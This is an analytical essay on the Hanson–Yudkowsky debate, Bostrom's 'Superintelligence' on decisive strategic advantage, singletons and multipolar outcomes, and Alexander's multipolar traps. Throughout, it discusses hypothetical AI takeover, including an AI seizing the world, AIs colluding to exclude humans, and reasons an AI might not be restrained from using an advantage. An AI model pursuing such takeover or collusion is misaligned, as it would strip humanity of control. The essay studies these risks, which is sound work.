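| The first humans | Almost completely, since other species could hardly learn from them or trade with them |
| Farming | About half: farmers took over some territory, and elsewhere the locals copied them and interbred with them |
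| Industry | Partly: northern Europe gained most, but its regions needed each other, and others copied them |

Hanson thought the gains had become more widely shared because information leaks more easily than it used to. But he had only three cases, and the first, the arrival of human intelligence, supports Yudkowsky, who thought it was the best comparison and farming a poor one. Hanson's trend should continue if rival AIs can copy each other as farmers did, but it is little guide if they are as closed to each other as separate species.

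Hanson expected copying because new technologies tend to begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. He argued that academic researchers start from scratch because they want to publish papers, while companies with customers try hard to be compatible. He also thought that a mind depends mainly on its content, meaning the many particular things it knows and can do, and much less on its architecture, or overall design. Content is easy to trade in pieces and takes a long time to collect. He compared a mind to a city, which works well because its people have gotten many details right, so a better street plan alone would not make a new city in the desert outgrow New York.

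In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson calculated that if researchers found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's power, its power would grow about a millionfold. He considered that nowhere near enough to overtake the world. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours for a week. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was compressing the scenario. People might spend years bringing the AI to the critical point, and after that it would need to become between a hundred and a million times as capable to reach advanced nanotechnology, which would then make further growth much easier. This version requires much less extreme early growth, but it depends on whether nanotechnology can do what Yudkowsky expected of it.

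### Hanson's warning about total war

On 29 November, in *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson turned from asking whether there would be one winner to asking what happens when people expect one. He was responding partly to Shulman, who doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulations would leave them to a private firm. Shulman argued that if a state could keep its emulations loyal, it could use them to create a global singleton by force.

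Hanson wrote that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", even without any fighting. A side that thinks the other will accept only total victory, and that every gain for one is a loss for the other, may decide never to cooperate and to put all its resources into growing and fighting. People can describe any new technology as a battle in such a war, because every technology helps some more than others. But most conflicts take place under law and property, where the winners seldom do the losers much harm. Hanson therefore asked people to avoid careless talk that might persuade others a total war had begun. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races they thought they had to win.

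The arms race between A and B shows when this warning applies. Suppose again that both like mutual restraint best, at 4 points. Being the only one armed is worth 3, both arming is worth 2, and being unarmed against an armed rival is worth 1. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will arm, restraint is worth 4 − 3p to A on average, and arming is worth 3 − p. Restraint is better as long as p is below one half. Talk that raises each side's estimate from 40 to 60 percent would make both arm, although their preferences haven't changed. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where being the only one armed is worth most, arming is better whatever p is, so the way people talk about the race can't create or prevent it.

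Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his comments on the post. He described three ways in which a technology might develop.

| Path of the technology | If developers share their advances | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Fairly steep | The leader controls only a small part of progress | The leader's advantage compounds until it dominates |
| Upward cliffs | One discovery may still let somebody take over | One discovery may let somebody take over |

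He thought expectations could be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He wrote that nanotechnology was probably an example of that case, but AI belonged to the third. Hanson replied that people can make any technology look winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way. He said that anyone who claims AI is naturally far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good additional argument, and that he hadn't yet seen one.

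### Yudkowsky's defense of singletons

Yudkowsky published a full answer, *Singletons Rule OK*, the next day. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton, and he cited Bostrom's note for the term. He argued that whether a technology does this is a factual question, separate from whether or how anyone should use the option. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would use it to seize everything, including the atoms in human bodies. To illustrate, he supposed that such an AI would value trading with people at 10 points and taking over the universe at 1,000. An AI with better goals might take control without killing anyone or telling anyone how to live.

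Yudkowsky also called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that if many agents can attack each other, they have to spend huge resources on defense and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, settlers will waste most of it in a race, as Hanson himself had calculated. And if nobody can see or stop what happens inside a privately owned star system, its owner could torture enormous numbers of captive minds there. Yudkowsky wanted the future to have rules that exclude these outcomes, and thought this required a singleton or something close to one.

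A singleton could also arise without a sudden jump. If AI turned out to be unable to improve itself quickly, Yudkowsky would support a constitutional system run by uploads, with a majority vote controlling the "root account", which on a computer can change anything. He called this his line of retreat, a plan in case he was wrong, and asked Hanson for one too.

Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky didn't think this was a real line of retreat, because it assumed that a large local jump must lead to war. Hanson then said that under Yudkowsky's assumptions he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. He agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind. But he thought that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like declaring war on everyone else,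 however kind the AI was supposed to be.

Yudkowsky objected that his project didn't fit Hanson's definition. He said that he cooperated with the rest of the world every time he went to a supermarket, had no wish to suppress dissent, and hadn't stabbed anybody. Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but it might seem like total war to the ant. He added that even if AI couldn't easily take over the world, projects that said they planned to do so might still start a serious conflict.

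Yudkowsky was right that having an option differs from using it, but this does little to answer Hanson's fear, because a government that sees a rival about to gain the option has to decide what to do before it knows how the rival will behave. Monteiro later described the same problem for weak states facing a single great power whose intentions they can't be sure of. Good intentions would help only if the project could prove them to outsiders, and Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI reliably good goals would be extremely difficult.

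In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, a reader called Chris expressed fear of any government with absolute power, and preferred rival powers and "lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton he could think of. He argued that rivalry would at least allow periods of "polycentric control", whereas a tyrant would sooner or later capture a singleton and nobody could ever remove him. Someone replied that the saying about power corrupting people was about humans, and that an AI need not have the same weakness.

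Another reader, Russell, thought neighbors could stop a torturer without a singleton if a hundred of them pointed powerful lasers at him. Carl answered that a shared moral code with ways to spread and defend itself was one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. Russell replied that, in that case, we already live in one. His reply shows the problem with Bostrom's broad definition. If any enforced norm counts as a singleton, Yudkowsky's preference for singletons is much less controversial, but it is no longer a reason to want one AI in control.

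### What the exchange left open

Hanson's second post in this exchange, *Stuck In Throat*, summarized Yudkowsky's position to find where they disagreed. Hanson agreed that if an AI could go from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week, and nobody could stop others from building one, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a safe one first. But he did not accept that it could happen so fast. His main objection was that a week is much shorter than both the usual lead of one team over another and the time others would need to react. He also asked whether an AI's makers could slow its growth near the human level to find out its goals, and whether fast emulations could monitor it.

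In these three posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about "winner take all" technologies, local growth and singletons, but did not use "unipolar" or "multipolar". Of the terms they used, Yudkowsky took only "singleton" from Bostrom.

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how steeply AI capabilities would rise, so they couldn't settle whether Hanson's warning applied to AI. They came closer to agreeing on what someone should do with overwhelming power. Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if somebody handed it to him. Hanson compared it to a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. He said he would take the ring if he thought someone else was about to grab it and that he himself would use it better, while accepting that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him first. Once he had it, he would think very carefully and ask for advice. Yudkowsky hoped that a good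 superintelligence would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background, and vanish when people no longer needed it.

They also disagreed about whether having many AIs would protect people. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if no AI got ahead of the others, all of them together could leave humanity far behind. Humans would be like a country that nobody could invest in and that couldn't adopt new technology. He thought that AIs with no particular concern for people could easily agree to exclude them. Hanson replied, as he did about ems, that the AIs wouldn't want to threaten the institutions that kept the peace among themselves. This concern might restrain AIs that can't tell which group would be attacked next, but it protects people much less if the AIs can clearly distinguish biological humans from themselves and trust each other not to target any other group.

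### The debate in person and the 2013 paper

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky suggested "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized" as short names for the two sides. The motion made the dispute a matter of degree. A company with 60 percent of the world economy might prove Yudkowsky right about first movers, but it wouldn't be a singleton if others could still resist it.

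Yudkowsky used the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a project in which a small team would combine published research with a few discoveries of its own. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights into intelligence. One of his reasons was that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, so the basic design of the brain can't be enormously complicated. Hanson compared the basement project to a James Bond villain inventing a whole set of advanced technologies on a private island. He thought a new machine would start far behind, because it would lack what billions of people had learned and passed on over thousands of years. Yudkowsky expected it to catch up by reading the internet.

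Hanson also argued that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people work on it. Yudkowsky then guessed that Jane Street used a language of its own, but an audience member corrected him, saying it was "not proprietary", only "esoteric". The firm had accepted a smaller community for a tool that suited it better, so competition doesn't always push everyone toward the most popular standard.

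Before the audience joined in, Yudkowsky separated two questions that he thought he and Hanson were mixing up: whether a machine could learn and invent vastly faster than people, and whether one group would get such a machine well before anyone else. Hanson agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said about the first and argued mainly about the second. He acknowledged a small chance that Yudkowsky was right about both, and he was glad that somebody was working on the problem.

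In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute testable. He proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves for the work it puts into improving itself. Each side could then state which curves it thought history had ruled out.

Suppose an AI's ability, y, grows at a rate proportional to yᵃ. If a is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the example of the researchers on computers. If a is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. We could learn a lot about speed by measuring a, but not whether there would be one winner, because an economy of many AIs could follow any of these curves as a group. To predict that, we would also need to know how much of each improvement stays with the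 AI that made it. Yudkowsky discussed local and distributed explosions in a separate section of the paper, and he presented the whole subject as an open problem.

### How the predictions have held up

During the debate, Yudkowsky posted a list of forecasts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for the following decade, and remarked that they weren't looking good. Hanson commented that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each one and a rival forecast of the same events. He and Yudkowsky gave few probabilities themselves, and people who have reviewed the debate still disagree about who did better.

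Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and thought its builders might be right that AI mainly lacked knowledge. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless, and it has played no important part in recent progress. Today's language models do depend on a huge amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they get it by training on human writing. He had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky was just as dismissive of neural networks, which are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. He thought researchers should first understand how intelligence works, but developers have made great progress without understanding in detail how their networks produce answers.

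He also suspected that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind roughly equal to a human one. This was a guess about what an excellent design could do, so it may still prove right. But training the leading models has taken vast amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can afford. AI development is therefore more concentrated than the broad economy of AI developers that Hanson described, and far too expensive to do in a basement.

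The record on sharing is mixed. Programmers routinely adapt someone else's trained network to a new task, or connect a language model to one that processes images. They can also train one model on another's answers, a kind of leak that helps followers. All this is much easier than Yudkowsky expected. But nobody has a simple way to move a particular piece of knowledge directly between language models that different companies trained from scratch, and developers still repeat a great deal of training that others have done.

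In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that it would count somewhat against his view if researchers built an AI that did many tasks well but couldn't redesign itself, and improved it fairly smoothly to the level of an average person. He thought this outcome less likely, but it is close to what has happened. He more firmly ruled out that such an AI could keep improving as smoothly past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion. AI systems now outperform experts at some kinds of work and still make elementary mistakes at others, so it's hard to say when this second claim can begin to be tested.

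*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the self-improvement loop has started, now that AI coding agents do a crucial part of AI engineering. Several companies offer such agents, which fits Hanson's expectation that the gains would spread, although a company may be using better agents than it sells.

Close competition doesn't guarantee many winners, however. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and AI doubles the speed of research once a developer reaches a certain point. In the six months before the follower reaches that point, the leader does a year's work at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but has twice as much work to catch up on. If AI made research a hundred times faster, the same six months would be worth fifty years of progress at the old pace.

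## Superintelligence and its multipolar chapter, 2014

Whether a short lead can become permanent is also a central question in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the book that brought "singleton" and "multipolar" to a wide readership. Bostrom divided the futures that might follow the arrival of superintelligent machines into two groups. Either one power gets far enough ahead to form a singleton, or several superintelligent powers go on competing, which he called a multipolar outcome. Chapter 5 explains how one power could win, and chapter 11 describes what might happen if none does. The book made the multipolar world, which Bostrom had mentioned only in passing in his 2005 note, the alternative to a singleton.

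### A lead large enough to take over

In chapter 5, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other kinds of power, big enough for a project to take over the world. The term describes what a project could do, so he asked separately whether a project with that advantage would go on to form a singleton. Whether a lead is big enough also depends on the competition. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the term, Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) note that a technology that could have let someone take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

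Whether anyone gets such an advantage depends largely on how long takeoff lasts and how much time separates the leading project from the next. To estimate that gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed over.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
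| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Long-range ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Such gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, which he defined as lasting hours, days or weeks, and shorter than a slow one, which takes many years or decades. He acknowledged that the figures are rough. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb matches the Soviet test of 1955, which his notes call the first true Soviet fusion bomb, but a Soviet bomb had already produced some fusion in 1953. All six cases also come from one rivalry, in which the follower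 often had spies and always had a strong reason to catch up.

A lead of six months is well within this range. Suppose that takeoff makes an AI 1,000 times as capable, growing at a constant percentage rate. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader is 1,000 times as capable as its rival for almost six months. If it lasts ten years, six months is a twentieth of the takeoff, so the leader is never more than about 1.4 times as capable (the twentieth root of 1,000).

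But the steepest part of a takeoff can matter more than its total length. If capability grows only tenfold in the first nine years and nine months of a ten-year takeoff, and then a hundredfold in the last three months, the rival is still in the slow part when the leader finishes, and the leader is about a hundred times as capable. Bostrom made this point with a one-year takeoff. An AI takes nine months to reach what he called the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. It then takes only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. If the first project has a six-month lead, it finishes three months before the second reaches the crossover.

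Rivals can also narrow the gap by copying. Bostrom compared them to racing cyclists, who face less wind when they ride close behind someone. A developer who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter. The leader might also keep its work secret or sabotage its competitors. Bostrom thought an AI would be better at this than a company, because all its parts could share the same goals and it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to bribe. But he pointed out in his notes that a thief could carry off an early AI on a portable memory device.

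Bostrom expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, and thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. He worried that governments would not notice such projects in time, partly because AI research required only a personal computer. The leading systems now need large data centers, which are much easier to find and attack, so a project today is less likely to get a decisive advantage before any government reacts.

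### Why the American nuclear monopoly didn't become a singleton

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom wrote that the country may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have threatened to bomb the industry of any country that started a nuclear program, and carried out the threat if necessary. It could also have offered to give up its monopoly in exchange for a strong world government, such as a United Nations with no vetoes and a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

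Both ideas had supporters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favored, for a few years, threatening war, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted to attack at once. The American government tried a version of the peaceful approach in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

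Bostrom listed several things that can stop a human organization from using a decisive advantage, and argued that each might fail to stop an AI.

| What can restrain people | Why it might not restrain an AI |
|---|---|
| They value extra resources less as they get more | It might value every extra unit equally |
| They follow moral rules, habits and social roles | It might do whatever best serves its goal |
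| They don't know how a seizure of power would turn out | It might predict the results much better |
| Conspirators fear each other | It might be a single agent with no partners |
| War costs too many lives and too much money | Better technology might make conquest cheap |

A state will typically refuse to risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of getting ten times as much. An agent that values each square mile equally would be indifferent, because it would have the same amount of land on average either way. At 11 percent, it would take the gamble.

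Conspirators who seize power can fall victim to the same kind of plot within their own group. If 60 people out of 100 take power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could later exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Each member therefore has a reason to keep to the existing rules. A single AI wouldn't face this problem, though Bostrom noted that the problem could arise again if a group of people controlled the AI.

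Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. It might also persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. If it then set up a fair and representative world government, he wasn't sure anyone would have a convincing moral objection.

These arguments about what an AI might be like depend heavily on its design. An AI that could satisfy its goals with modest resources would have much less reason to gamble. An AI also may not be a single agent. A company might run a million copies of one system for different customers, and if the copies pursued different goals, they would have partners to fear as well.

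### What the first readers disputed

In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace summarized chapter 5 and published a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a large alliance, because a small group gains more by selling an invention than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to jump about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else. Its work would then be worth about $10 trillion, roughly a sixth of world output by the figure in Bostrom's notes.

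In the comments, Diego Caleiro replied that this was too strict, because a project might need to overpower only the major armies and could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano answered that a thousandfold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with robbing others.

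He did think a takeover was possible if AI research suddenly became the world's most valuable resource. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most people. So the two disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump was, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had.

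Grace also argued that copies of one AI could together produce far more than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because they might work for thousands of different owners. She wrote that new technologies usually turn out this way, and gave the example of writing. It could have seemed a good candidate for rapid self-improvement, but a lone inventor of writing would still probably have been wrong to hoard it in the hope of taking power.

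The commenters also looked for historical cases. Joshua Fox suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others pointed out that European diseases had weakened the defenders and that many of the empires' local enemies had joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI could find human allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a war. The conquests show that a small group can win without superior numbers, but the help the invaders received makes it hard to say how much of their success was due to technology.

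Fox thought the United States might also have been able to dominate the world in its first years with the bomb. A commenter called Lumifer objected that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing a huge amount of territory and industry to Germany. Lumifer thought a few bombed cities wouldn't have stopped it, and that it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that no small group within it could easily have taken over. If Lumifer was right, the American case shows only that a government held back from a war it might not have won, and is weaker evidence of how anyone would treat a decisive advantage.

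An AI could also cause a disaster without dominating the world. One that destroyed civilization and then broke down without people to maintain it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. An online argument map, also titled *Superintelligence*, lists the formation of a singleton among the book's premises for concluding that humanity could quickly become extinct. Removing that premise would weaken this argument, but it wouldn't show that a world with several dangerous AIs is safe.

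### Horses, wages and capital

Bostrom opened Chapter 11 by contrasting a "unipolar outcome", in which one superintelligence uses a decisive advantage to establish a singleton, with a multipolar one, in which several superintelligent agencies compete. He argued that the multipolar case was worth studying because some people might hope that several AIs would keep each other in check, and because such a world might arise without anyone intending it.

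Bostrom thought the two cases called for different methods. A singleton's behavior depends almost entirely on its values, so outsiders can say little about it without knowing them. When there are many agents, each limits what the others can do, and economics, game theory and evolutionary theory can help predict the results. He began with an economy of cheap digital minds, light regulation and secure property, a model he credited mainly to Hanson. He explained in his notes that he chose it because standard economics makes it the easiest to analyze, and that it isn't necessarily the most likely or desirable.

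His main comparison was with horses. Carriages and plows made horses more useful, but cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* adds that earlier inventions such as canals had raised the productivity of horses many times over, and that railways had taken some of their work without ending demand for them. Demand collapsed only when the internal combustion engine provided a general substitute. In 1915, a tractor company was still assuring readers of its sales booklet that farmers would always have to keep some horses.

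The American horse population later recovered to nearly 10 million, mostly because richer people could afford to ride for pleasure. Bostrom thought people might similarly keep some jobs as artists, athletes or leaders if customers preferred a human. In other jobs, wages would fall to about the cost of running a machine, as in Hanson's em economy.

The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's first session on chapter 11, quotes a talk in which he expected smart machines always to complement human workers. People who were good at working with the machines would become extremely wealthy and pay others for personal services, such as motivation and companionship. *Superintelligence 17* responds that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run. Cowen's view therefore depends on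 there still being work that machines can't do, or that customers won't accept from them.

Unlike horses, humans can own capital. Bostrom put the long-run share of world income at about 30 percent for owners of capital and 70 percent for workers. If machines did all the work, almost all income would go to the owners. If total income also rose from 100 to 1,000, the owners' income would grow from 30 to nearly 1,000, while wages would fall from 70 to almost nothing.

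Many people would start with nothing to invest. About 30 percent of people in Denmark and Sweden, for example, reported debts larger than their assets. Pension funds, charity or taxes might help those without capital. Bostrom calculated that paying everyone on Earth $90,000 a year would have cost about ten times world output when he wrote. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth-century rate, it would cost about 3 percent of world output, and an intelligence explosion might produce that much growth far sooner.

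### Population growth and the limits of property

This prosperity might not last if populations kept growing. For most of history, people lived under Malthusian conditions, in which the population grows until most people have just enough to survive and replace themselves. Economic growth has outpaced population growth only since the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom thought this exception was probably temporary, because groups that chose to have many children would become a larger part of the population. Digital minds could end it very quickly, since the number of digital minds can double in minutes if there is hardware to run them.

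One reader suggested that people could avoid this limit by spreading through space. Another replied in *Superintelligence 17* that the volume settlers can reach at a limited speed grows only with the cube of time. A population that doubles at regular intervals will eventually outgrow that volume, however slowly it starts.

Private property would protect some people. A clan that limited its numbers could remain rich while another grew until its members were barely surviving. But if governments kept taking from the first clan to support the second, everyone might end up equally poor. Bostrom also thought machines might earn higher returns than humans because they would be better investors. Humans' share of wealth would then shrink toward zero, although the amount they owned could still rise if the economy grew fast enough.

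All this requires the machines to respect human property. Bostrom's notes cite Shulman's warning that a digital society running 1,000 times faster than ours would go through about 50,000 subjective years in the rest of one human life. With a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe in each of those years, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. Bostrom suggested that humans would need a more stable digital order, "perhaps a singleton that gradually improves its own stability", so a multipolar world might be safe for humans only if it became a singleton.

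### The working lives of digital minds

Bostrom then considered the welfare of the machines themselves, which might matter most because conscious machine workers could far outnumber humans. Like Hanson, he thought very low wages would leave little economic difference between free workers and slaves. If the law required higher wages, investors could copy workers willing to hand back the extra money.

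Many workers might live for only a day, like Hanson's spurs. An owner could delete a tired emulation instead of letting it sleep, then start a rested copy from a saved file. A shop assistant might only need to remember new information for 20 minutes, but an author would have to keep the same memories for much longer. Employers could train a few workers for years and make millions of copies of the best. They would probably choose workers who weren't troubled by the prospect of deletion.

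It is uncertain whether these workers would be happy. People in surveys usually say they are quite happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thought this was poor evidence about minds whose moods an owner could adjust. Owners would choose whatever mood produced the most work. If that was enthusiasm, the workers might live very well, especially since beautiful virtual surroundings would be cheap. If it was anxious concentration, they might spend decades in something close to pain. Bostrom thought nobody could rule out the second possibility, though he didn't claim it was likely.

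Competition might then remove consciousness altogether. Bostrom repeated his outsourcing argument from *The Future of Human Evolution* and called the resulting society a "Disneyland without children".

Bostrom also gave a reason to doubt that evolution tends toward valuable things. If life died out on 99.9999 percent of planets before anyone there could consider the question, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of apparent progress, as we do. Our own history therefore gives little evidence that progress was likely or that it will continue.

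Bostrom again argued that auditors could replace art and other displays of a person's qualities. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why men don't already show women an accountant's report on their wealth and fitness. Someone replied that the first man to do so would look strange, and that people usually send the same signal in several ways. This objection suggests that customs can preserve an inefficient practice for a long time, though they might do so less well among minds that copy themselves in minutes and compete for every computer.

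### How a multipolar world might end

In the last third of chapter 11, Bostrom asks whether a singleton could still form after several powers had become superintelligent. He saw this as a possible continuation of the historical trend toward larger political units. His notes show that the size of this trend depends heavily on how it is measured. The largest political unit has grown from perhaps a hundred people to over a billion, about a ten-millionfold increase. But a tribe of a hundred may once have held a thousandth of the world's population, so the largest unit's share has grown only about a hundredfold.

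One possible cause is a second technological jump. Emulations might learn to build self-improving AI, for instance, and the first power to have it might gain a decisive advantage even with a short lead. If research ran 1,000 times faster than today, a three-day lead would be worth about eight years of research at the present speed. Bostrom noted that this wouldn't help the leader if spies and imitators also worked 1,000 times faster. He also thought attacking might become less dangerous, because digital minds could restore themselves from backups after a counterattack.

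Organizations might also become better at growing. Large firms and states lose some efficiency because their members have their own interests. Shulman suggested that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. The members would need to share the same goal, and copying alone doesn't ensure that. Bostrom explained that if a selfish person were copied, the original and the copy would each care about themselves.

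A state could use this method to staff its army and police with loyal copies and replace them before their loyalties changed. That would make a coup much less likely and might allow one government to control far more people. The method gives less reason to expect a single government in the end, because several states could use it equally well.

The third possibility is a treaty. Superintelligent powers would gain a lot by avoiding wars and arms races, but they would need to check that everyone was keeping the agreement. Lie detectors might help, although a leader could order a violation and then erase the memory of having done so. Bostrom suggested that the parties could jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. An agency that could enforce agreements about their vital security would in effect be a singleton.

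The powers would still have to divide the gains. Suppose an AI can irrevocably commit itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 99 percent, and can prove this to the others. They must then accept the remaining 1 percent or get nothing. But if they have already committed to refusing unfair offers, the threat is useless. Whoever commits first has the advantage, and two powers that make incompatible commitments may go to war. Bostrom hoped they would settle on some shared idea of fairness.

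Bostrom saw no clear reason why bargaining would take long if the powers were ever going to agree. If they didn't agree, they might fight, and either the winner would form a singleton or the conflict might never end. This leaves out stable rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for more than 40 years through deterrence and limited agreements, although they never agreed to a common government and neither conquered the other. Superintelligent powers might not be able to do the same, especially if new weapons kept upsetting the balance, but Bostrom needed to show this before treating stable rivalry as so unlikely.

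### One chapter of fifteen

One of the book's fifteen chapters, about 25 of its 260 pages, is about the multipolar case. Around 16 of those pages cover the economy and the lives of digital minds, and 8 cover how the competition might end. Bostrom then returns to the problem of keeping a single superintelligence safe, saying that a multipolar world would leave this problem unsolved and add new ones. Focusing on a single superintelligence makes sense if competition soon gives way to a singleton, but the period of competition would still matter because it could decide whose values the singleton had.

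According to the notes to *Superintelligence 17*, the small space given to multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect a wider agreement that singletons are more likely or more important. Readers of that session disagreed about the odds. One expected governments to use the first superintelligence to stop anyone else from building one. Another replied that there might be no chance to do this if several countries reached superintelligence gradually.

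Economics also affected the kind of competitors that chapter 11 describes. For most of the chapter they are workers, investors and clans who live under laws, and in the last part they become powers that might attack each other. International relations theory would have been useful there, but the notes to chapters 5 and 11 cite no theory of polarity, and the bibliography contains nothing by Waltz, Wendt, Wohlforth or Monteiro. In chapter 5, Bostrom cited economists on why firms grow and researchers on arms races and patent races. In chapter 11, he acknowledged that a review of the political science and economics of political integration could fill a volume, and discussed only a few factors.

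The word "unipolar" appears twice in these two chapters, both times in chapter 11, and isn't in the index. At the start of the chapter, Bostrom used it for an outcome in which a single superintelligence forms a singleton. Near the end, he used it for any singleton that arises before or during the transition to machine intelligence, which could include a world government run by people. A singleton that several powers created by treaty after the transition would fit neither description.

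A multipolar outcome can turn into a singleton, so Bostrom's two categories can apply to the same world at different times. They also leave out a world with only one superintelligence that armed states could still resist, which would have neither a singleton nor several competing superintelligences.

Readers soon broadened the term "multipolar". By January 2015, *Superintelligence 17* was defining a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world, a definition that doesn't require superintelligence. The forum entry by Raemon and Dakara gives almost the same definition and links it to Bostrom's book.

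## How the words have been used since 2014

Since 2014, writers have used "unipolar" and "multipolar" to count machines, companies, countries and running copies of a single program. They seldom say when they change what they are counting, so two people can give the same future opposite labels. The blogger Scott Alexander made the broadest use of the words, and one of the earliest, when he discussed *Superintelligence* in the summer it came out and connected it with a much more general worry about competition.

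### Multipolar traps

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, used "multipolar trap" to mean a coordination problem in which competition forces every party to give up something all of them value. He argued that such a system can persist even though everyone in it hates it and nobody keeps it going on purpose, because each person is responding sensibly to what the others do.

One of his examples is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their free time making art. Once there are ten thousand rats, the island can't feed any more, and some of each generation die. A group that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members than the rest, so eventually no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out. The survivors are still hungry, because every other group has given up art too.

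Alexander gave 14 examples, including arms races, sweatshops and cancer, in which cells that copy themselves without limit outgrow their neighbors until the body dies. Some examples involve whole countries, and one involves only two prisoners. "Multipolar" in this sense means that several things compete and nothing above them can make them stop. The competitors don't have to be great powers, or even agents, since a cancer cell doesn't decide anything.

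Alexander's multipolar traps don't all work in the same way. In one, he imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen obeys for fear of the others. If they all stopped at once, nobody would want to start again, so they need only a way to be sure that everyone will stop together. In an arms race that works like a prisoner's dilemma, each party would still be tempted to rearm after everyone had disarmed, so the parties may need permanent enforcement. Using one name for both problems can make a permanent enforcer seem necessary when it isn't.

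Alexander thought four things had kept such traps from destroying everything people value. There are still spare resources. Bodies have limits, so an owner who starves slaves gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. People also coordinate through governments, guilds, religions and friendships. He expected technology to weaken the first three. For instance, a coffee plantation has to offer wages that attract workers until a robot can pick the coffee. Technology might improve coordination, but people couldn't coordinate against a superintelligence stronger than all of them combined.

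He therefore hoped for a single superintelligence with human values, which he called a "Gardener". Like Bostrom, he thought that one country couldn't protect its values for long while competing with others, but a Gardener in charge of the whole universe would have no rivals. He thought a fast intelligence explosion might put one entity far enough ahead to take charge. He wrote that we would be "super-doomed" if several were likely to reach superintelligence at once.

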